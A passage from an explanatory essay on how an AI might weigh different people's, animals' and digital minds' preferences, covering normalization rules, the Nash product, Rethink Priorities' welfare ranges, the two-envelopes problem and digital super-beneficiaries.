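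The same thing happens with Ann and Ben. Ben sorts the options into good and bad, as the absolutist does, while Ann has one favourite and cares little about the differences between the rest. Variance normalization reduces the influence of people like Ben. Whether this is right depends on what the scale is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish between describing how strong preferences are and sharing out influence fairly, but do not choose between these aims. Equal say fits the second aim better. We could believe that Ben feels more strongly than Ann and still think it unfair to let him decide more often.

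### How unchosen options change the result

Both rules can reverse their choice between A and B when another option is added or removed. Suppose a new option, E, is worth 0 to Ann and −100 to Ben. For each case, the table shows the winner, followed by its score and then the score of its rival (A or B).

| Options | 0–1 rule | Variance normalization |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B (1.05 to 1) | A (2.35 to 2.12) |
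| Without D | B (1.05 to 1) | B (2.23 to 2.17) |
| With A listed twice | B (1.05 to 1) | B (2.14 to 2.07) |
| With E | A (1.5 to 1.05) | A (2.53 to 1.46) |

Adding E doubles Ben's range, so moving from A to B now raises his utility by only 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, while it still lowers Ann's by 0.95. The AI therefore switches from B to A because E is possible, even though nobody wants E and the AI has no reason to choose it.

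This is a bigger problem for an AI than for a committee voting on a fixed list. An AI that can invent technologies, institutions or successors to itself will keep discovering outcomes that are better or worse than any it knew before. Each discovery can change how much Ann's wishes count relative to Ben's, even though neither has changed their mind. People who control which options the AI develops could use this to get the outcomes they want. Armstrong also worries that counting the worst outcome opens the 0–1 rule to extortion.

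Normalizing utilities separately for each decision can even make the AI's choices cyclic. When there are only two options, both rules give the same utility gap to everyone who prefers one to the other, so adding up the utilities amounts to a majority vote. If three people rank X, Y and Z as in the voting cycle described earlier, the AI would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond by normalizing utilities once, over all the decisions that might arise, and weighting each set of options by its probability before any evidence came in. An AI that thought of E would then have no reason to rescale Ben's utilities, because the original calculation would already have allowed for E. This also lets a decision matter more to one person than to another, which is impossible if the AI normalizes everyone's utilities again for each decision.

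But the result now depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose D has a weight of d in the calculation, and A, B and C share the rest equally. Variance normalization picks A if d is above about 4% and B if it is below. Ann and Ben may also disagree about the probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that combining the preferences of people with different beliefs requires a shared set of probabilities anyway. They accept that their calculation would be very hard to carry out. They say they are offering a criterion of what is right rather than a method for deciding, so the designers of an AI would still need a method.

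Armstrong, who worked with the three on these rules, is less convinced that variance normalization is best. Of the rules in his comparison, only the 0–1 rule is unaffected by duplicate options. Under variance normalization, listing A twice makes A lose, as the table shows. We could avoid this by splitting A's weight between the two copies, but then we would have to decide which options count as the same.

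Irrelevant details cause a related problem. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and Ann cares only about what the AI does when it rains, while Ben cares only about what it does when the sun shines. The AI then starts making separate plans for rainy days with odd and even dates, though nobody cares about the difference. Most combinations of two plans are middling for Ann, because a good plan for one set of dates is often paired with a worse plan for the other. Her standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so her wishes count about 41% more against Ben's. Her range stays the same, because the AI can still use her best plan, or her worst, on all rainy days.

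### Whether equal ranges mean equal satisfaction

Another kind of argument for the 0–1 rule is that no other rule can compare people if utility just represents the strength of their preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report that the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued this in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995). One reason to think so is that if Ann and Ben each get their favourite option, each has got everything they wanted from the choice, and nothing in their preferences suggests that one is more satisfied than the other.

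The 0–1 rule can be used to argue against preference satisfaction as a theory of well-being. Suppose Ann's options range from a slightly dull evening to a pleasant one, and Ben's from torture to an ordinary life. The rule treats the two ranges as equal. If it is the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, and we are sure that Ben has more at stake, then well-being must involve something besides satisfied preferences. An AI that maximized the sum of 0–1 utilities would then not be maximizing well-being.

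Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that Hausman is clearly mistaken, since variance normalization and other rules also put preferences on a common scale. This shows that the 0–1 rule is not the only possible convention, but it is weaker evidence that the other rules measure satisfaction, because the argument for them is that they give people equal influence. These rules also wouldn't help with the torture example, since they too use only the pattern of each person's utilities and ignore how people would experience the options.

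### People with one acceptable outcome

Variance normalization can also give one person control of everything. In the LessWrong post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg (2025) imagines a man, also called Bob, who finds exactly one outcome acceptable and considers all others equally bad. If there are N equally weighted options, Bob's standard deviation is about 1/√N of the gap between his favourite and the rest, so after normalization that gap is worth about √N. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is worth 2. Bob can therefore match 100 such people who all oppose him if there are 40,000 options, and eight billion if there are about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

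That is a huge number of options, but a powerful AI would have more. Cederborg points out that it could choose among all the successors it might build, and that most people would find a great many of these nearly ideal and a great many nearly worthless. Bob would therefore get whatever he wanted, even if he wanted everyone else to suffer. Weighting the options by probability does not solve the problem, because the less likely Bob's favourite is, the larger his normalized gap becomes. Under the 0–1 rule, his gap is 1, and any two people who each have as much at stake can outvote him.

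Someone could also pretend to be like Bob. Under variance normalization Ben loses to Ann, but if he claims C is worth 0 to him, his standard deviation falls to 43.3 and B wins by 2.43 to 2.35. Armstrong notes that all the rules he considers can reward lying, although variance normalization resists it in some cases where people don't know each other's preferences.

The designers could try to exclude preferences for harming others. Discussing a related proposal in the comments on his post, Cederborg argues that such a filter would miss many cases. A religious believer may feel no hatred for heretics and still think that an AI that doesn't punish them is unethical. He thinks each person needs real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. Adding up everyone's preferences does not provide this, since a large enough total can outweigh any individual's objection to being hurt.

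### Multiplying gains instead of adding utilities

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, avoids choosing a unit. It requires a fallback d, the outcome that follows if people fail to agree. Among the options that leave nobody worse off than d, the rule picks the x that maximizes

(u_Ann(x) − u_Ann(d)) × (u_Ben(x) − u_Ben(d)).

Doubling Ann's utilities doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. Adding a constant to them changes nothing, because subtracting the fallback's utility removes it. With D as the fallback, B scores 5 × 100 = 500. A and C score 0, since each gives one person no gain. Adding E to the list makes no difference.

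If the AI can also choose lotteries, it can achieve a higher product than B does. A 47% chance of A and a 53% chance of B give Ann an expected utility of 50 and Ben about 53, for a product of about 2,630. Preferring this lottery to both A and B violates one of Harsanyi's assumptions, since a society that maximizes expected utility never prefers a lottery to both of its possible outcomes.

The result now depends heavily on the choice of fallback, as it did before on the choice of unit. If the fallback is E instead of D, A scores 100 × 100 = 10,000 and B scores 5 × 200 = 1,000, so A wins. Ben loses B because failing to agree would now be worse for him. Anyone who can threaten him with E gains from this. Cederborg finds a similar flaw in a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates bargain on people's behalf, knowing that chance will settle the vote if they cannot agree. A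 person who would use a lucky draw to make everyone else suffer can demand concessions for giving up that plan, and can demand more if the suffering would be worse.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people find the Nash product or the utilitarian sum more appealing. They asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals shortened waits or journeys, lengthened lives, or lowered the cost of a medical visit. In one case, the options saved the groups these amounts per visit:

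| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $1 | $51 | $51 | 103 | 2,601 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

In the main set of cases where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option 54% of the time and the utilitarian one 17% of the time, compared with 33% for each under random guessing. With charts, they chose the Nash option 67% to 76% of the time. This held even when the only chart showed each proposal's sum as an area, which should have favoured the utilitarian option. Participants also preferred the Nash product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, and to a rule that favours the worst-off group.

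These answers are good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing. They are weaker evidence against adding up utilities, because the survey's totals were of dollars, days or years, not utilities. A utilitarian who thinks that the first $50 helps a group more than twice as much as the next $50 would also choose the third proposal. Moore and colleagues note that maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms, which is one way to express such diminishing returns. The survey also avoided the two hardest questions, how to compare gains between groups and where to set the fallback, by giving every group's gains in the same unit and always setting the fallback at 1.

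### Agreed norms instead of aggregated preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the goal that all these rules share. They doubt that a utility function can capture even one person's values, since people may have no fixed rate for trading, say, friendship against achievement. They add that when many people are involved, total preference satisfaction may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that maximizing it would be intractable and would reward people for misreporting what they want. They propose many AI systems, each following norms suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms.

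This would remove some of the conflicts. An assistant can help Ann plan her week without comparing her happiness with Ben's. People can also agree on a norm for different reasons, without agreeing on how much each gains from it. And a norm can limit which factors an AI considers, so an AI that schedules surgeries might consider medical urgency and ignore how badly each patient wants to go first.

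But "most urgent first" is still an interpersonal comparison, because it treats one patient's need as greater than another's. Someone also has to define urgency before the AI can apply it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list prioritarian and egalitarian ways of eliciting people's judgments among the alternatives. If these give extra weight to people who are worse off, they require a judgment about who is worse off. Negotiation also reintroduces the fallback. If Ann and Ben cannot agree on a norm, either the existing arrangement continues, which favours whoever likes it, or some procedure decides between them.

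Norms therefore move most of the problem from the AI's calculations to the writing of its rules. That can be an improvement. A hospital can publish its definition of urgency, and patients can dispute it and have it changed, whereas few people would notice that Ben had lost B because an AI discovered E.

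## Weighing animals and digital minds against people

People can tell each other about their pains and choose among the same options, and they have much the same nervous system. This helps us estimate how Ann's scale compares with Ben's, but doesn't settle it. A chicken can choose between two floors to stand on, but it can't tell us how much its leg hurts, and we can't offer it the lotteries that gave Ann's B a utility of 5. Few options matter to both a chicken and a person. Their brains also differ far more than two people's do, so we have less reason to assume that they feel similar things equally strongly. An AI whose decisions affect farm animals or other AI systems cannot avoid weighing them against people, because leaving a being out of the sum gives it a weight of zero.

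### Feeling more or showing more

Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, imagines a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion. Scientists can estimate from behaviour and physiology how far each change would move an animal along its own welfare scale, but they have no formula for converting lungfish units into lion units. An animal that reacts more strongly than another may not feel more, because species may differ in how much they show. Prey species, for example, often stay silent when in pain so that predators don't notice their weakness.

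Suppose a fright raises one animal's heart rate by 40 beats a minute and another's by 20, and each increase is the largest that animal ever shows. The first animal is twice as frightened if equal feelings produce equal reactions, but the two are equally frightened if they have the same capacity for fear. Browning argues that any comparison relies on one of these two assumptions, and that similar brains and a shared evolutionary history can support them. This support is fairly good among mammals, whose brain structures for emotion seem to have a common origin, but it weakens for more distantly related species.

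### The Moral Weight Project

The research organization Rethink Priorities tried to supply the missing conversion in its Moral Weight Project, which ran from 2021 to 2022. Bob Fischer and colleagues estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an individual can experience, and the project sets the human range at 1. A moral weight is how much one kind of being's welfare counts relative to another's. To convert ranges into weights, the project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

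Nobody can measure the intensity of an experience directly, so the researchers looked for traits that might correlate with it. Pleasure and pain plausibly evolved to mark what matters and to help animals compare options and learn. Animals with more complex thought, decisions and emotions may therefore be capable of more intense experiences. The researchers searched the literature for over 90 such traits, including parental care and reversal learning (dropping a behaviour that no longer earns a reward).

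The researchers then used several models to turn these findings into welfare ranges. In the main group of models, a species' score is essentially the share of the traits it has. According to *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project*, this group carries 60% of the weight and a neurophysiological model carries 30%. The researchers combined the models by random simulation and adjusted the results for the chance that a species feels nothing, and for evidence that some animals experience more per second than humans do.

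| | Median welfare range | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |

In an example from Rethink Priorities, a chicken's welfare range is 0.1, and cage-free housing moves a hen from half as badly off as she could be to a quarter. If good and bad experiences can be equally intense, the change is worth 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025 of a healthy human year, for each hen each year. Forty hens would together gain as much in a year as one person who gets an extra healthy year. A welfare range measures intensity at a moment and ignores lifespan, so it does not by itself show how many chickens equal one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity of a human who lives 80.

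Choice experiments could show how much a hen minds her cage compared with going hungry, but only on her own scale. The welfare range converts her scale to ours. The conversion depends on inferring intensity of feeling from an animal's traits, and nothing in the data shows that an animal with half the traits feels pain half as intensely. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it has no independent way to check its estimates.

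*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* shows how much the project's results depend on that step. Its medians are close to what we get by multiplying the share of behavioural traits a species has by the probability that it is sentient. Rethink Priorities agrees that scoring traits as present or absent is crude. If reversal learning had ten levels and shrimp reached only the second, the estimates could change a great deal, but the literature rarely allows such grading.

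The same post criticizes the project for setting neuron counts aside. In the discussion, the project's side replied that giving neuron counts much more weight would change little, because animals' counts are not a tiny fraction of humans'. It added that even a 20% credence that animals have no welfare range wouldn't cut the estimates tenfold. That is true, but it doesn't justify treating a count of traits as a measure of intensity.

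Another objection is that the review found few traits that animals clearly lack, partly because nobody had looked for them. Rethink Priorities thinks this might justify lowering its estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%, and says it already counts missing data against the animals. It estimates that rejecting hedonism would lower them by at most about two thirds. Its median estimate is higher for bees than for salmon, which its researchers find implausible but could not correct without being arbitrary. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far but argues that many people put too much trust in its numbers, which Rethink Priorities itself calls placeholders.

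### The two-envelopes problem

Someone who uses these ranges to maximize expected welfare needs the average estimate for each animal, which can be far from the median. For shrimp, the 5% chance of a range above 1.149 adds at least 0.057 to the average, nearly twice the median. But the average also depends on whose welfare serves as the unit.

Suppose a chicken's welfare range is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 of a human's.

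| | Human as unit | Chicken as unit |
|---|---|---|
| If the chicken's range is a hundredth of ours | human 1, chicken 0.01 | human 100, chicken 1 |
| If the ranges are equal | human 1, chicken 1 | human 1, chicken 1 |
| Average | human 1, chicken **0.505** | human **50.5**, chicken 1 |

If we use a human as the unit, a chicken counts for 0.505 of a human. If we use a chicken as the unit, a human counts for 50.5 chickens, so a chicken counts for about 0.02 of a human. If we can give either one human or each of ten chickens the same relief relative to their welfare ranges, the first method favours the chickens by 5.05 to 1, and the second favours the human by 50.5 to 10.

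The 25-fold gap comes from the first row. Changing the unit multiplies both numbers in that row by 100 and leaves the second row unchanged. The possibility that chickens matter little then has 100 times as much influence on the average, even though we think it just as likely. Doubling Ann's utilities changed the winner in the same way. The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other. Whichever you hold, the other seems to contain 1.25 times as much on average, so you seem to have a reason to keep switching.

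Brian Tomasik says in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* that the answer depends on what we are unsure about. If we have decided that welfare is a certain kind of brain activity, and have measured it in humans but not in chickens, then only the chicken's value is unknown, and 0.505 is the right average. If we instead know everything about both brains but can't decide whether a small brain's pain matters as much as a large one's, we are torn between two moral views. Each has its own utility function, and we have no basis for scaling one against the other.

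Tomasik considers the 0–1 rule for such cases. If the options are to help the human, the ten chickens, everyone or no one, the rule produces a tie, as if each chicken counted for 0.1. But he rejects it as a general solution. It would often recommend selfishness to someone unsure whether anyone else's welfare matters, because bringing your own welfare close to its maximum is much easier than doing the same for every animal on Earth. He prefers a moral parliament, in which each view gets a faction and the factions bargain over how to spend their resources. A parliament can split a charity budget, but it doesn't give an AI a single weight to use in its calculations. When the options can't be divided, the outcome again depends on what happens if the factions fail to agree.

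Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for keeping the human as the unit of comparison because we know how bad pain is from having felt it. Learning that we have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would not make a headache matter less. We don't know how far a chicken has something similar, but that is a factual question. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, defends Rethink Priorities' estimates in the same way. The project assumes one moral theory, and its uncertainty is only about which traits are evidence of strong feelings.

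Aliens who adopted this solution would take their own pain as the unit. Each side could then conclude that the other's members matter more, even if both agreed on every probability. In the comments on Shiller's post, titotal describes a human and an alien who can save only one of two crewmates, one human and one alien, and who think that moral worth depends on the number of neurons. Each gives a 50% chance that the other species has the same number, a 25% chance that it has ten times as many, and a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many. Each concludes that the other's crewmate is worth about three of their own. The situation is symmetrical, so titotal thinks the reasoning must be wrong.

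Shiller and St. Jules reply that the human and the alien have different evidence, because each has felt only one kind of pain. Their reply seems right about pain, but it doesn't help much with neurons, because nobody can count neurons by introspection.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, adds that someone with no memory of any experience could pay a penny to favour humans and then, after feeling pain and adopting it as the unit, pay two pennies to switch back. Shiller answers that this requires strange probabilities. If human and alien pain can each have a strength of only 1 or 2, someone who finds that human pain has a strength of 2 can no longer think that alien pain might be twice as strong. St. Jules says that people are never in this position, because they start from their own experience. He grants that an AI might be, and says it could then use a moral parliament.

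The unit can also be unclear within one species. St. Jules notes that we may be unsure whether a person's pain matters half as much as a frustrated preference or twice as much, which raises the same problem. He suggests calculating separately for each human reference point and using something like a parliament to choose between the results. His solution also requires that there be a fact about how closely a chicken's suffering resembles ours. According to Shiller, Tomasik and Carl Shulman think that which states count as suffering is partly a moral question. Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens.

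### Equal shares for shrimp and software

One could avoid estimating welfare ranges by rescaling each individual's welfare to run from 0 to 1. A shrimp would then count as much as a person, which is about 32 times its median weight in the Moral Weight Project. St. Jules observes that normalizing by range or variance could let animals outweigh humans by sheer numbers.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that "equal say" rules may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. If we describe the thermostat as preferring 20 degrees to anything else, its utilities run from 0 to 1 like anyone's. They object that such rules ignore psychological complexity and the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something.

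Copying digital minds causes another problem. Suppose 100 people want one thing and a program wants another, and each has the same gap between the two options on the 0–1 scale. The program loses by 100 to 1, but if its owner makes another 100 copies, it wins by 101 to 100. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share a vote with them, and that we would probably want the same rule for people if they could duplicate themselves. This rule prevents anyone from winning elections by buying hardware to run more copies. It works less well for welfare, because if 1,000 copies can each suffer, giving each a thousandth of a share treats their combined suffering as no worse than one individual's.

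### Digital minds with stronger claims than ours

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximizing total utility would seem to require giving them everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make this a practical problem. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

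Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways this could happen. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure than people do. Natural selection would tend to make pain stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures are as strong as our worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure about superhumanly strong preferences, because preferences alone provide no common unit for comparing programs, just as they provide none for comparing Ann and Ben.

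Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that the argument conflates one individual who outweighs us with a large population that does so collectively. If digital minds worked just like human brains, a billion of them could outweigh us without any of them feeling more than a person does. St. Jules argues in *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* that comparisons become vaguer the more differently two minds work. The argument from numbers is therefore strongest for close copies of human minds. To show that a single alien kind of mind feels a thousand times as much as we do, we would need the sort of comparison that is already hard to make between humans and shrimp.

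Even a basic income could run into the problem. If digital minds qualified and multiplied quickly, an equal payment to everyone could fall below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would give digital minds all resources and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. They recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it over 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. The compromise avoids the need for an exact exchange rate between humans and digital minds, but the human share would have to be protected once humans are a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds to support the arrangement, and ask whether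 engineering their consent would be wrong.

### Welfare estimates for current AI systems

Applying the Moral Weight Project's method to a language model would probably give it a high score. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that language agents, which use language models to plan and act, are very close to adult humans in behavioural complexity. But a chicken's behaviour is evidence about its feelings partly because chickens and humans share ancestors and have similar nervous systems. A language model can learn to describe despair from human writing whether or not it feels any. Shiller advises against simply extending the project's method to non-biological systems.

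Researchers have begun to look for states in AI systems that work like pleasure and pain. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews an attempt by Ren and colleagues to measure language models' "experienced utility", meaning how good or bad an experience is as it happens. They claim only to have found functional pleasure and pain, and take no position on whether the models are conscious.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes another study, in which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model, such as repeated rejection of its work. The paper proposes checking whether different measures of such a state agree and whether the state predicts behaviour in new settings. If a model has been fine-tuned to change its functional welfare, researchers should also check that it still differs from the original when both get the same conversation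 history. Passing these tests would be good evidence that the state is real and affects behaviour, but the tests don't measure how the model's worst state compares with a person's burn or headache.

Forecasts of the total welfare of digital minds have mostly avoided comparing each mind's capacity for welfare with a human's. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, told participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems will have observable traits such as agency and personality, not how much each can feel. A comment on *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration* points out that conscious AI systems might still have negligible welfare. If each system's capacity for welfare could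 be anywhere from a thousandth of ours to ten times ours, even an exact count of a billion systems would leave their combined capacity anywhere from that of a million people to that of ten billion.
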